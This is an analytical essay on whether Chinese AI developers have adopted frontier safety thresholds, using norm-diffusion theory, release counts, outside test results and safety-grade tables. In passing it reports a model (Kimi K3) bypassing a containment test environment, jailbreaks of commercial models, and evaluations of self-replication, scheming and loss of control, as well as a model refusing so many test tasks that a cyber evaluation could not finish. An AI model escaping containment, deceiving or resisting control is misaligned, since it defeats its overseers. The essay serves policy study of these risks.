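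Criticism of violators has mostly been directed abroad. The Straits Times reports that in September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in a government outlet that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could threaten China's critical infrastructure. A government could issue that warning about a rival's technology without caring about the threshold norm. The month before, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a British test environment meant to contain it. A public rebuke of Moonshot would have been better evidence that the government had internalized the norm.

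Talk of human control is also compatible with more than one idea of safety. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in ChinaTalk that Beijing had moved misuse and loss of control much higher on its agenda without settling its view of them, as people involved in the policy process told him in September 2025. He has heard conflicting accounts of how officials reacted to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026, with some playing them down and others shaken.

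In November 2025, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, set out its priorities for AI safety in a 58-page report, which Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China describes. CAICT based them on how severe a harm would be, how likely it was and how mature the technology behind it was. It gave loss of control over human-level AI a medium-to-low priority. CAICT thought the harm would be very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

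Giving a risk low priority for now is a reasonable way to divide a limited budget, and people who do so may still take the risk seriously. But setting thresholds in advance is meant to avoid arguments about likelihood when a dangerous model arrives. An institute that fully accepted this reasoning would probably already want thresholds for loss of control, even if it thought the danger remote.

In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, AI Safety in China reports. But the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these additions, and CAICT gave no date for the rest.

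Binding rules have moved more slowly than speeches. AI Safety in China reports that the country's revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI that created no new legal requirements, and that the first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms, not frontier risks. In an interview quoted by ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that China does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models and relies mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government in time.

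Some experts want much more, including Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who has proposed giving the central government legal power to suspend the development or deployment of especially dangerous systems. In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the group's first meeting, he called for anticipating frontier risks. In the spiral model's terms, China now shows some features of prescriptive status, including new institutions and leaders who routinely refer to human control of AI, but it has not yet changed its law to match.

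### Testing without a foreign audience

DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for frontier risks without disclosing the results. This is some of the better evidence for internalization, because a company that wanted only to impress foreigners would have published the results. The evidence is still thin, since outsiders cannot tell how demanding the tests were or what DeepSeek did with the results. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy presupposes some kind of testing before release, but a public policy could also have been written for appearances.

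CAICT's tests are better documented. In 2025 it examined fifteen open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", its safest category. When people without expertise asked the models for attack code in plain language, they got working code in 32.7% of attempts. In 9.5% of cases the output could do real harm without any changes. The models resisted requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes only 53.7% of the time.

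These results are unflattering to China's best-known developers, and CAICT published them in a long Chinese-language report, so it was probably not trying to impress foreigners. CAICT evidently considers cyberattacks with AI a real danger and spends money measuring it.

There was a domestic audience, however. CAICT runs its tests with the AI Industry Alliance, whose members include the companies being tested. ChinAI notes that companies could register for the 2026 round and would receive certificates, which they can presumably show to customers and officials. It also notes that CAICT anonymized most of the results it reported, which limits the embarrassment for any one company. Risse and Sikkink cite the political scientist James Fearon, who says that ordinary rules take the form "Do X to get Y" while norms take the form "Good people do X". In these terms, a company that takes a test to get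 a certificate is following an ordinary rule.

The tests also took place after the models were released, so they could not act as a threshold for release. All fifteen models were open-source, and a high-risk grade could not keep a model from people who had already downloaded it. The developers may still have used the results to improve later models.

Much Chinese testing serves other purposes. According to Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26*, a substantial part of the tests that the internet regulator sets for Chinese models is based on the Party's own definition of safety. CAICT and the company Ant Group, for instance, found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories and labeled this a new content security risk. Sheehan thinks such obligations help explain why Chinese labs' testing for frontier risks falls far short of American labs'. Companies that have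 a lot of mandatory compliance work add little voluntary testing.

Staffing is difficult to interpret for the same reason. ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety in August 2026. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the department grew out of a data team, and its work includes sourcing, generating and cleaning training data. Such a team could do useful safety work, but its existence does not show that ByteDance employs anyone to look for dangerous capabilities.

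### A company that tests in private

The fourth premise has the least support. Yao and Xue can advise the government, but executives at Alibaba or DeepSeek decide when to release a model, and they have to consider their competitors. In *Why Comply?* (2001), Checkel found that domestic institutions limit how far persuasion changes compliance. Chinese scientists who have been persuaded have established ways to advise ministries, but it is much less obvious how they would influence a company's release decisions.

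A company that tests every model for dangerous capabilities, publishes nothing and has never delayed a release may or may not have internalized safety norms. It may be sincerely cautious and have built only models that passed. Or it may test in case a regulator asks, or because executives want to know what they are selling, and would release a dangerous model anyway.

The absence of delays is stronger evidence against a company's commitment when its models are more likely to have reached a threshold. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an observer sees a 50% chance that a company would hold back a model that reached a threshold. All companies with that commitment test in private, and so do half of those without it. Learning that the company tests in private raises the probability of commitment to 67%. Learning that it has never delayed a model then lowers the probability to 64% if there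 was a 10% chance that any of its models reached a threshold, and to 29% if there was an 80% chance.

A clean record is therefore stronger evidence against a company when its models are more capable. The lower figure may be about right for a small developer, but the chance is probably much higher for a leading lab in late 2026. AI Safety in China reported in August that several models had crossed a key threshold on Concordia AI's own monitoring platform.

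Even if this company were sincerely cautious, it would have internalized only part of the threshold norm, which also includes publishing a plan. There are decent reasons to keep test results private, because attackers can learn from them what a model is good for, but those reasons do not explain why the company has no public plan. To learn whether it is sincere, an outsider would need to know who receives the test results, whether any of those people can stop a launch, and what they did the first time a model failed.

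## Strategic mimicry

In strategic mimicry, an actor deliberately adopts a norm's visible form to gain standing or benefits, without intending to adopt the practice. The opposite case is a company that tests its models in private and announces nothing. Mimicry is an obvious suspicion when a company signs a safety pledge and then publishes nothing.

But a broken promise is mimicry only if the company intended to break it when it signed. Outsiders rarely learn what a company intended, and several more innocent explanations fit much the same record.

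### Innocent ways to break a promise

One form of mimicry is copying under uncertainty. DiMaggio and Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that when managers understand a technology poorly or have unclear goals, they model their organization on others that look successful. Their example is Japan in the late nineteenth century, which sent officials to study the courts, army and police in France and the navy and postal system in Britain. Japan intended the institutions it copied to work. A Chinese developer might likewise borrow OpenAI's wording because it is unsure what a safety policy should contain, and fully intend to follow it.

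*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) describes how schools and hospitals adopt the departments and procedures that society expects of them, even when these get in the way of daily work. They then let the work diverge from the formal structure and avoid inspecting either too closely. Staff assume in good faith that everyone else is doing their job. An AI company's policy team could likewise sign a pledge in good faith, while the engineers who release models never read it.

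Meyer and Rowan called this separation decoupling. Here the word means any lasting gap between an organization's formal policy and what it does, whatever the motive, so mimicry is only one of several possible causes.

A sincere signatory can also fail because it lacks the money, staff or technical knowledge to do what it promised. In principle, such a company should later behave differently from a mimic.

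| Explanation | Intention when signing | Later behavior that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic mimicry | To get the benefit without the practice | Effort goes where outsiders look and stops when they lose interest |
| Copying under uncertainty | To do what leading developers do | The company copies useless parts along with useful ones, and updates when the leaders do |
| Decoupling without deceit | Often sincere, but the signers do not control releases | Some staff try to close the gap once somebody points it out |
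| Lack of capacity | To keep the promise | Practice improves with money, staff or outside help |

### Election monitors and bank rules

The best-known study of mimicry in international politics, Hyde's *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011), examines why leaders who plan to cheat in elections invite foreign observers. Observers were rare in the early 1960s, but by 2006 they attended about four in five national elections. Hyde argues that governments confident of an honest vote invited observers first, to prove their honesty. Western governments and donors rewarded them, and refusing observers began to look like an admission of fraud. Leaders who meant to cheat then invited observers too, hoping to hide the fraud or get away with a mild report.

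Strategic mimicry can establish a norm through rewards and suspicion alone, without the campaigners who persuade others in Finnemore and Sikkink's account.

Inviting election observers is risky for governments that cheat, however, because observers enter polling stations and sometimes catch people stuffing ballot boxes. Signing the Seoul commitments did not give outsiders access to any laboratory. A signature is therefore much weaker evidence of good faith than an invitation to observers, and even those invitations often came from governments that cheated.

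Walter (2008) studied a closer parallel in *Governing Finance*. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand adopted international standards for bank supervision, accounting and corporate governance, under pressure from foreign investors and, in most cases, the International Monetary Fund. Walter found a good deal of "mock compliance", in which a government formally adopts a standard but actual behavior departs from it. For example, a regulator might adopt a strict rule on bad loans but let a troubled bank delay reporting its losses.

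Walter expected mock compliance where real compliance would be costly for domestic firms and hard for outsiders to check. Governments complied better with a standard for publishing economic data, which was cheap to follow and easy for anyone to verify. In frontier safety, publishing a framework is cheap and visible, while testing a model thoroughly and holding it back if it fails is expensive and mostly hidden. By Walter's reasoning, a company that is only mimicking compliance would publish a framework but skimp on testing.

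### Rewards and costs of signing

The argument that Chinese companies adopted the threshold norm for show has three premises: signing brings them standing, customers or investors; it requires little of them; and they have not put the norm into practice. The conclusion is that they never meant to do more than sign.

The first premise is plausible but poorly documented. Zhipu (now Z.ai) got its name on a British government list next to OpenAI and Google, as the only Chinese company there. A young company looking for foreign customers would value that, but it is hard to point to a contract or an investment that followed from it. The signature also gave Zhipu no protection in Washington. The United States put the company on a trade blacklist in January 2025, less than a month before its framework was due, and the Future of Life Institute notes that Z.ai denies American allegations of military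 ties. If Zhipu had signed for standing in the West, it then had less reason to go on to the next step. (G42, which wanted American chips, had a clearer reward in view.)

The second premise is stronger because the Seoul commitments have no inspectors and no penalties. MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before frameworks were due, and neither appeared on METR's list of published policies that December. A company that signs but doesn't follow through risks only later embarrassment, and only if somebody keeps track.

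### 857 releases

Only the third premise can be tested with numbers. SemiAnalysis's count of 857 releases covers Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. *Reuters* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, gives the counting rule. A release counted if the developer had published specific results for that named model on harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards).

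This rule is generous because a developer could satisfy it with a toxicity score, without testing whether the model could help somebody build a weapon. Even so, only 31 releases (3.6%) qualified, nine of them by launch. China Economic Review also reports that SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result for the specific model.

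The timing matters for the threshold norm because a test run after launch cannot inform the decision to launch. People who repeat the 3.6% figure tend to leave out the timing. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes those releases as accompanied by a safety report, although 22 of the 31 results appeared only later.

ПРАЙМ reports that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish such tests.

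That changed within weeks. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, describing the model's abilities, risks and test results. According to Thorbecke, the card included independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model while keeping a more powerful version closed. Thorbecke does not assess how demanding these measures were, but several required the companies to give something up. Moonshot, for example, sold a less capable product than it could have.

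So the third premise was close to true of the public record until September 2026, and has been getting less true since.

### Testing the models directly

Outsiders can test some models themselves instead of relying on what developers publish. SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model whose weights (the trained numbers that make it work) anyone can download. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in cyber and biology tests GLM-5.2 trailed two leading American models, Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, by just a few months. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test.

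Z.ai promised at Seoul to identify severe risks and set out safeguards against them. It then released a capable model with no apparent safeguard against the tasks in SaferAI's test. This result is stronger evidence for the mimicry argument than the 857-model count, because it concerns what a signatory's product does rather than what the signatory chose to reveal.

Lack of capacity explains only part of this. Nobody yet knows how to keep safeguards in place once people can download and modify a model, and The Next Web points out that Z.ai can protect only the version it hosts itself. But developers routinely train models to refuse some requests before releasing them, and Chinese developers already do this for politically sensitive requests. Z.ai could have done the same for attack code. It may have judged that refusals are pointless in a model whose users can remove them. That would be a defensible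 engineering view, but an odd one for a company that had promised safeguards.

SaferAI's test cannot show that Z.ai broke a threshold, because Z.ai has never published one. This is a practical advantage of having no framework.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform also gets around the disclosure problem by testing Chinese and Western models itself. The organization's newsletter reported that several models had crossed one of the platform's key thresholds by August 2026. Concordia AI set these thresholds and no developer promised to respect them, so crossing one does not break a promise. But it does make the lack of a framework more serious, because the developer can no longer assume that its models are too weak to need one. Thorbecke mentions similar work by a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University, which tested five leading open-weight models and found early ingredients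 of a loss of human control.

### Private tests, regulators and small models

Defenders of the Chinese companies have good replies to the SemiAnalysis count, the simplest being that a company can test a model without publishing the results, as DeepSeek reportedly has. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice because it relies on public information.

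This is a serious objection to using the count as evidence about testing, because unpublished tests and tests that never took place look the same in SemiAnalysis's data. The objection is much weaker against the rest of the evidence. A framework is by definition a public document, so Z.ai cannot have kept the promise in private, and private testing would not change how GLM-5.2 responded to SaferAI.

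A second reply, which has some merit, is that Chinese companies answer to regulators, who see things the public does not. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) found that mandatory content labeling and incident reporting gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to remove unlawful output, retrain their models if necessary and report to the authorities. By contrast, OpenAI told the Institute for its summer 2026 index that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body.

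But the regulators mostly ask about unlawful content, and the Institute notes that the reporting duties are not directly tied to catastrophic risks. SemiAnalysis found that Beijing's binding rules deal mainly with applications and their effects on users, and do not require frontier developers to evaluate dangerous capabilities. Graham Webster of Stanford told The Next Web that the rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the stated concerns of a new state-led benchmark were data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. The reply therefore explains why Chinese companies might neglect public disclosure in general, but gives little reason to think that they report the results of bioweapons tests to a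 ministry.

The third reply is that the denominator is too large. Nine companies released 857 models, about 95 each, and no company has built 95 frontier models. Many of these must be small or specialized models, and some of those, such as speech transcription models, don't need a bioweapons evaluation.

If only one release in ten was powerful enough to need a safety evaluation, and every published result belonged to one of those, the share with a result would rise from 3.6% to 36%. The share with a result by launch would still be only about 10%. Including small models therefore makes the 3.6% figure nearly useless as a measure of how companies treat dangerous ones. But even on these generous assumptions, most of the powerful models were released without a published result.

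Seven of the nine companies also never signed the Seoul commitments. They had made no international promise, so their silence cannot be mimicry. Some of them did sign the domestic pledge, which calls for stronger assessment of how people might abuse AI in frontier fields but does not specify which abuses or how much risk is unacceptable. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers dismissed such commitments as generic.

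### Western signatories fall short too

The last reply poses the biggest problem for the view that Chinese practice is an imitation of genuine Western practice. Nearly all the frameworks in SaferAI's 2025 ratings were Western, and the median score was about 18%. The Future of Life Institute's grades from summer 2026 are not much better.

| Developer | Signed at Seoul | Published framework | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade |
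|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba | No | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

Mistral, a French company, has the same record as Z.ai on the Seoul promise but received lower grades. xAI published a framework but ranked below Z.ai overall, partly because its models had caused more documented harm.

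xAI's framework also shows how little a published threshold can mean. It had what most of its competitors lacked, actual numbers. An earlier comparison by the Future of Life Institute describes them: xAI's models should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. But xAI did not connect either number to a particular safeguard. In 2026 a reviewer judged its thresholds effectively non-binding, because no defined person or body had the authority to enforce them. If mimicry means having the form without the practice, this is a better specimen than anything Z.ai has produced.

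Even the leading companies have gaps in their safety practices. OpenAI indicated that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. The index lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress, but the Institute cannot verify companies' self-reports. Safeguards that look strong can also fail. According to The Next Web, researchers at the nonprofit Far.ai bypassed those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 with hundreds of all-purpose jailbreaks.

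This evidence shows that empty adoption is not peculiar to China. The Chinese companies may still be engaging in mimicry, since the poor record of Californian companies is not evidence that Chinese ones are sincere, and mimicry could be common everywhere. The leading American and British companies also still do better on risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all earned a C+ and could show documented tests of dangerous capabilities, while Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all failed.

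### Z.ai's missing framework

Z.ai is the best test of the argument's conclusion because it was the first Chinese company to make the promise and did so in the most specific form. Its framework was due by 10 February 2025. The Future of Life Institute found none in its late 2025 comparison and none by 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. Z.ai also published no framework for GLM-5.2 and did not reply when TechCrunch asked about it.

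Zhipu's grades have changed without much of a trend. It received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), then a D that winter and a D- the following summer.

Strategic mimicry explains Z.ai's behavior poorly. Walter's work suggests that a company adopting a norm for show would do the easy, visible part and neglect the difficult, hidden part. Publishing a framework is among the easiest and most visible kinds of safety work, yet Z.ai had not published one by the Paris summit. Lack of capacity is a weak excuse, since METR offers free samples and help with writing a framework. A vague document like xAI's would have satisfied most of the audience.

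Z.ai has instead taken steps that bring less publicity. It completed the Institute's safety survey, and reviewers found it more transparent than its Chinese peers. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only leader of the nine companies to sign the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Signing required no sacrifice and binds nobody, so a mimic could have signed too. But the signature was probably not aimed at investors, because the statement calls for prohibiting the AI industry's most ambitious product.

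Strategic mimicry remains possible if the signature at Seoul was all the display Zhipu needed and the blacklisting removed its reason to do more. Decoupling without deceit fits at least as well: the chief executive believes in the cause and signs commitments, but nobody has the job of turning them into policy. The Institute's reviewers favored a third explanation, that Z.ai leaves safety strategy to the government, which they called "complete passivity". All three explanations reflect poorly on the company, but only mimicry involves an intention to deceive.

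The argument therefore shows less than its supporters would like. It establishes that the practice lagged badly behind the promise, but not why. The missing document is weak evidence for mimicry in particular, even though it looks like the most damning detail.

### When a hollow promise starts to bind

A promise made insincerely can still have real effects, as tactical concessions do in the spiral model. Hyde's *The Observer Effect in International Politics* (2007) describes a more mechanical version of this in Armenia's 2003 presidential election. Observers visited polling stations in a pattern close to random, so Hyde could compare the stations they visited with the rest. The incumbent's share of the first-round vote was about six percentage points lower where observers had been, and the government's reasons for inviting them made no difference to this effect.

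What happened in Armenia depended on access to the model. Most AI companies control who may examine their models and when, but a developer that releases its weights gives up that control. SaferAI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission, and so could anyone else. The Chinese preference for open models makes misuse harder to prevent, but it also makes a hollow safety promise easier to expose.

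Public exposure changes a company's behavior only if it harms the company, and so far it has not harmed Z.ai much. METR lists Z.ai among the signatories without a framework, and the Future of Life Institute keeps recommending that it publish one, but Z.ai has continued to release models. The criticism would probably have more effect if Chinese officials or large customers repeated it.

The autumn's improvements do not yet show that earlier promises had any effect. Tencent and DeepSeek had both signed the domestic pledge in December 2024, but Thorbecke attributes the improvements to the debate abroad about existential risk and to growing pressure at home, including plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. Companies that expect regulation would be taking these steps whether or not they had signed a pledge.

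Mimicry can also improve a norm indirectly by making easy signals worthless. In Hyde's account, once cheating governments also invited observers, an invitation no longer distinguished honest governments, and outsiders had reason to look harder at what the observers found. Something like this may be happening with AI. A signature was news in 2024, but by 2026 critics were asking for frameworks, results for specific models and independent testers. Tencent's system card responds to these later demands, and it would be much harder to fake than a signature.

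DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 gives critics more specific commitments to cite than the industry pledge did, because it contains risk tiers and a procedure for approving releases. If DeepSeek skips that procedure for a future model, an employee or journalist who finds out can identify the promise it broke.

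## Localization in China's safety frameworks

Strategic mimicry means adopting a norm's language without its practice. Chinese institutions have also openly changed the language, putting red lines, risk grades and early warnings into their own documents alongside priorities that are absent from the Seoul text. This is localization if they kept the core of the threshold norm, and the norm may then last longer in China than a direct copy would. Otherwise, China has a different norm with similar wording.

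### How local actors rebuild a foreign norm

The theory of localization comes from Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* (2004). Acharya objected that early research on how norms spread treated foreign campaigners as teachers and local resistance as illegitimate. Later scholars asked whether a foreign norm matched domestic culture, but they tended to treat the match as fixed. Acharya argued that local people can create the match by reshaping the foreign idea to fit what they already believe and do.

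The argument draws on historians of Southeast Asia. The region's early rulers borrowed the Hindu idea of a universal sovereign because local religion had no equivalent and the idea raised their standing. They kept the older belief that a ruler had an innate spiritual energy, and the borrowed idea made that belief more prominent.

Localization begins with resistance, because local actors doubt that the foreign norm is useful or fear that it will undermine what they already have. It continues only if some of them come to see the norm as a way to strengthen their own institutions. These actors frame the norm for a local audience, then graft it onto established local norms and prune the parts that don't fit. Local practice may also shift a little. Finally, new institutions and policies develop from the combined norms. The older local norms remain and may win recognition abroad through their association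 with the foreign one.

Acharya names four conditions for progress:

1. Parts of the existing order are still strong and legitimate, while other parts look discredited or unable to cope with a new problem.
2. Credible local advocates exist, and their audience does not take them for stooges of outsiders. A society with a reputation for being unique is more likely to localize.
3. Some existing norm offers a place to attach the foreign one, so that borrowing adds to local norms without replacing them.
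4. The borrowing gives some local norms a chance of wider recognition.

Acharya uses the term "displacement" for cases where a foreign norm replaces a local one outright. The campaign against foot-binding in China achieved this, partly because Chinese reformers already wanted to improve the status of women. A 1930s campaign against female circumcision in Kenya failed because nationalists saw the practice as part of their identity. Localization can eventually lead to displacement once people have grown used to the new norm.

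### What ASEAN accepted and refused

Acharya tested the theory on two 1990s proposals for changing the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). One drew on common security, a European idea from a 1982 commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme. Its supporters wanted rivals to build security together in inclusive institutions instead of relying on deterrence. Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders proposed an Asian body modeled on the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe.

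ASEAN's members were wary of an Asian version of the European body because it had binding obligations and intrusive inspections, while ASEAN preferred to work informally. An Asian version would also give outside powers a role in the region, contrary to ASEAN's official goal of minimizing their influence.

ASEAN-ISIS, a network of Southeast Asian think tanks, made common security acceptable by helping to recast it as "cooperative security" in discussions with Western scholars. The new version kept the inclusiveness and the rejection of deterrence, but dropped the legal obligations and the European link between a country's domestic politics and regional security. The result was the ASEAN Regional Forum, which first met in 1994 and included China, Russia and the United States. It had voluntary confidence-building measures and no secretariat, and its ministers met only in ASEAN countries. ASEAN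 gave up its goal of keeping outside powers at a distance, which Singapore and Thailand already doubted, but kept its most important norm, that members do not interfere in one another's internal affairs.

The other proposal directly challenged the norm of noninterference. After the financial crisis of 1997, Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, called for "flexible engagement", under which members could openly discuss a neighbor's domestic problems if these affected the region. The idea came partly from Western thinking about humanitarian intervention, although Pitsuwan had removed any mention of coercion or sanctions. It still failed, because members credited noninterference with keeping the peace among them and ASEAN had no tradition of promoting human rights to which he could connect the idea. His main ally was the Malaysian politician Anwar Ibrahim, and their peers saw both men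 as agents of the West.

Anyone going by the preferences of powerful states would have predicted the opposite results. The United States initially opposed cooperative security, and flexible engagement was closer to what Western governments wanted from ASEAN. This makes Acharya's account more convincing, though two cases from one organization are a small sample.

### When pruning becomes rejection

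ASEAN's reply to Pitsuwan is also an example of rejecting a proposal while appearing to adopt it. The members nominally adopted "enhanced interaction" and created a group of three ministers to help prevent political and security crises. They then told the group to stay out of members' internal affairs, even though the purpose of the proposal was to allow involvement in them.

Ruland's *Constructing Regionalism Domestically* describes a subtler case in Indonesia. After the same crisis, people involved in Indonesian foreign policy championed European ideas of regional integration but blended them with older local worldviews. The European ideas gave new legitimacy to an existing ambition to lead the region. Regional organizations can therefore come to look alike in rhetoric and structure while their norms still differ.

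A safety framework is localized when a local norm determines some of what is kept from the foreign original and what is dropped. A framework that is only translated has the foreign content in Chinese, perhaps with a local slogan in the preface that could be deleted without changing what anyone has to do.

Acharya requires pruning to leave a norm's "core attributes" intact but gives no method for identifying them, so it is unclear how much local actors can cut before they have a different norm. ASEAN, for example, cut binding obligations and inspections from common security. Someone who considered verification central to the European model could reasonably say that ASEAN had rejected that model. If analysts are free to choose the core attributes afterward, they can classify almost any rejection as localization.

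So it is better to define the core of the threshold norm before reading the Chinese texts. One workable criterion is whether, under a given framework, a finding about a model's capabilities can still stop its release, at least until safeguards are ready. If it can't, a developer can test a model, learn that it is dangerous and release it without breaking any rule.

This criterion deliberately does not specify who sets or enforces the threshold, since a Chinese version might well give those jobs to the state. It is also fairly lenient, because a document passes if it allows for a stop, even if the threshold is too vague to have much effect. Even so, some of the Western developers that originated the norm do not pass easily, because their promises to pause now depend on what competitors do.

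### The promise that the industry pledge left out

The Seoul signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep a severe risk below its threshold.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes this promise alongside the AI Industry Alliance's pledge. The Chinese signatories promised to test a model before release, keep testing it throughout its life, and promptly fix security holes and other risks. Zhang and colleagues read the later clause on misuse "in frontier fields" as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

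The pledge keeps the testing but drops the thresholds and the promise not to deploy, so it fails the criterion. Signatories promise to look for problems and act on them, but not to hold a model back, even if they find it could help somebody build a weapon.

Even some of the testing was already required. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before launch. Providers have to show, among other things, that their models uphold core socialist values and do not discriminate. Chinese regulators can therefore already stop a release, but they designed the assessment mainly to control content. The assessment is an obvious local basis for a capability threshold, but the industry pledge did not use it.

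### Red and yellow lines in Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI kept the red lines that the industry pledge left out. Their framework starts from these red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept. One is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents.

The analyst then works out how a model could help bring about that outcome by considering together the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the capability that enables it, which the laboratory abbreviates as E-T-C. For example, a model's ability to find the mistakes in a failed laboratory procedure matters more if an extremist with some training can reach the model through an unmonitored service than if only vetted scientists can use it. Concrete threat scenarios of this kind become yellow lines, which are early warnings that a red line is getting closer.

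The two lines create three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine release with continuous monitoring. In the yellow zone, it needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk. This framework clearly meets the criterion, and it improves on the Seoul text in one respect, because it sets out what developers should do at the yellow line, before a model's risks become intolerable.

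Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied these lines to eighteen models, including several from Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. For cyberattacks, the researchers had models break into servers to find hidden text. For biology, they tested whether models could spot errors in laboratory protocols. For self-replication, they tested whether an AI agent could install a working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision.

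| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Researchers could not rule out yellow for most models |
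| Collusion between AI agents | No zone, because capability alone does not settle the risk |

No model crossed a red line, though newer models tended to score lower on safety for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable.

The biological finding shows the difference between a model framework and a company's own. Zhang and colleagues recount that in May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold. Two months later, Shanghai AI Lab had a similar doubt about most of the eighteen models it assessed and called for more detailed threat modeling. It could do little more because the developers had already released all eighteen, thirteen as downloadable open models, and it is hard to see how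 anyone could move a downloaded model to "controlled deployment".

The Shanghai framework also draws more on foreign work than it appears to. The laboratory cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR when describing the problem. The framework recommends foreign benchmarks for dangerous biological knowledge, and the laboratory's testing software included Inspect, which Britain's AI Safety Institute developed.

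The most distinctive local element is the "AI-45° Law", the laboratory's principle that safety and capability should advance at the same pace, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph. The principle fits the official Chinese habit of pairing development with safety, but the zones would work the same way without it. The E-T-C analysis is a more substantial addition, but developers outside China could use it unchanged, and the Seoul text already allowed thresholds to depend on how people use a model.

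By the earlier distinction, the framework is closer to a good translation than to localization. Shared methods make Chinese and foreign test results easier to compare, but this approach also leaves the framework with little support from older Chinese norms if officials or companies find its red lines inconvenient.

### Innovation first in Framework 3.0

The state's AI Safety Governance Framework is the opposite, with plenty of local support but no obvious red line. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls version 1.0 a declaration and version 2.0 an instruction manual. Version 1.0 already covered AI assistance with nuclear and biochemical weapons and, as an extreme scenario, AI that escapes human control. Version 2.0 added more than thirty measures for different stages of a system's life, such as a way to roll a model back to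 an earlier version. Version 3.0 keeps the basic structure but focuses much more on AI agents, which have their own appendix.

TC260's opening statement of principles puts innovation first, but also makes preventing safety risks the starting point and goal of governance. To serve both aims, regulators are to use "sandboxes", controlled settings in which developers can try new technology and correct mistakes, while acting promptly on risks to the public, national security and human survival. But the statement does not settle which aim takes priority when a capable model is ready for release and its safeguards are not, which is the situation developers' thresholds are meant to address. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, which may explain why they feel less need to settle the question in advance.

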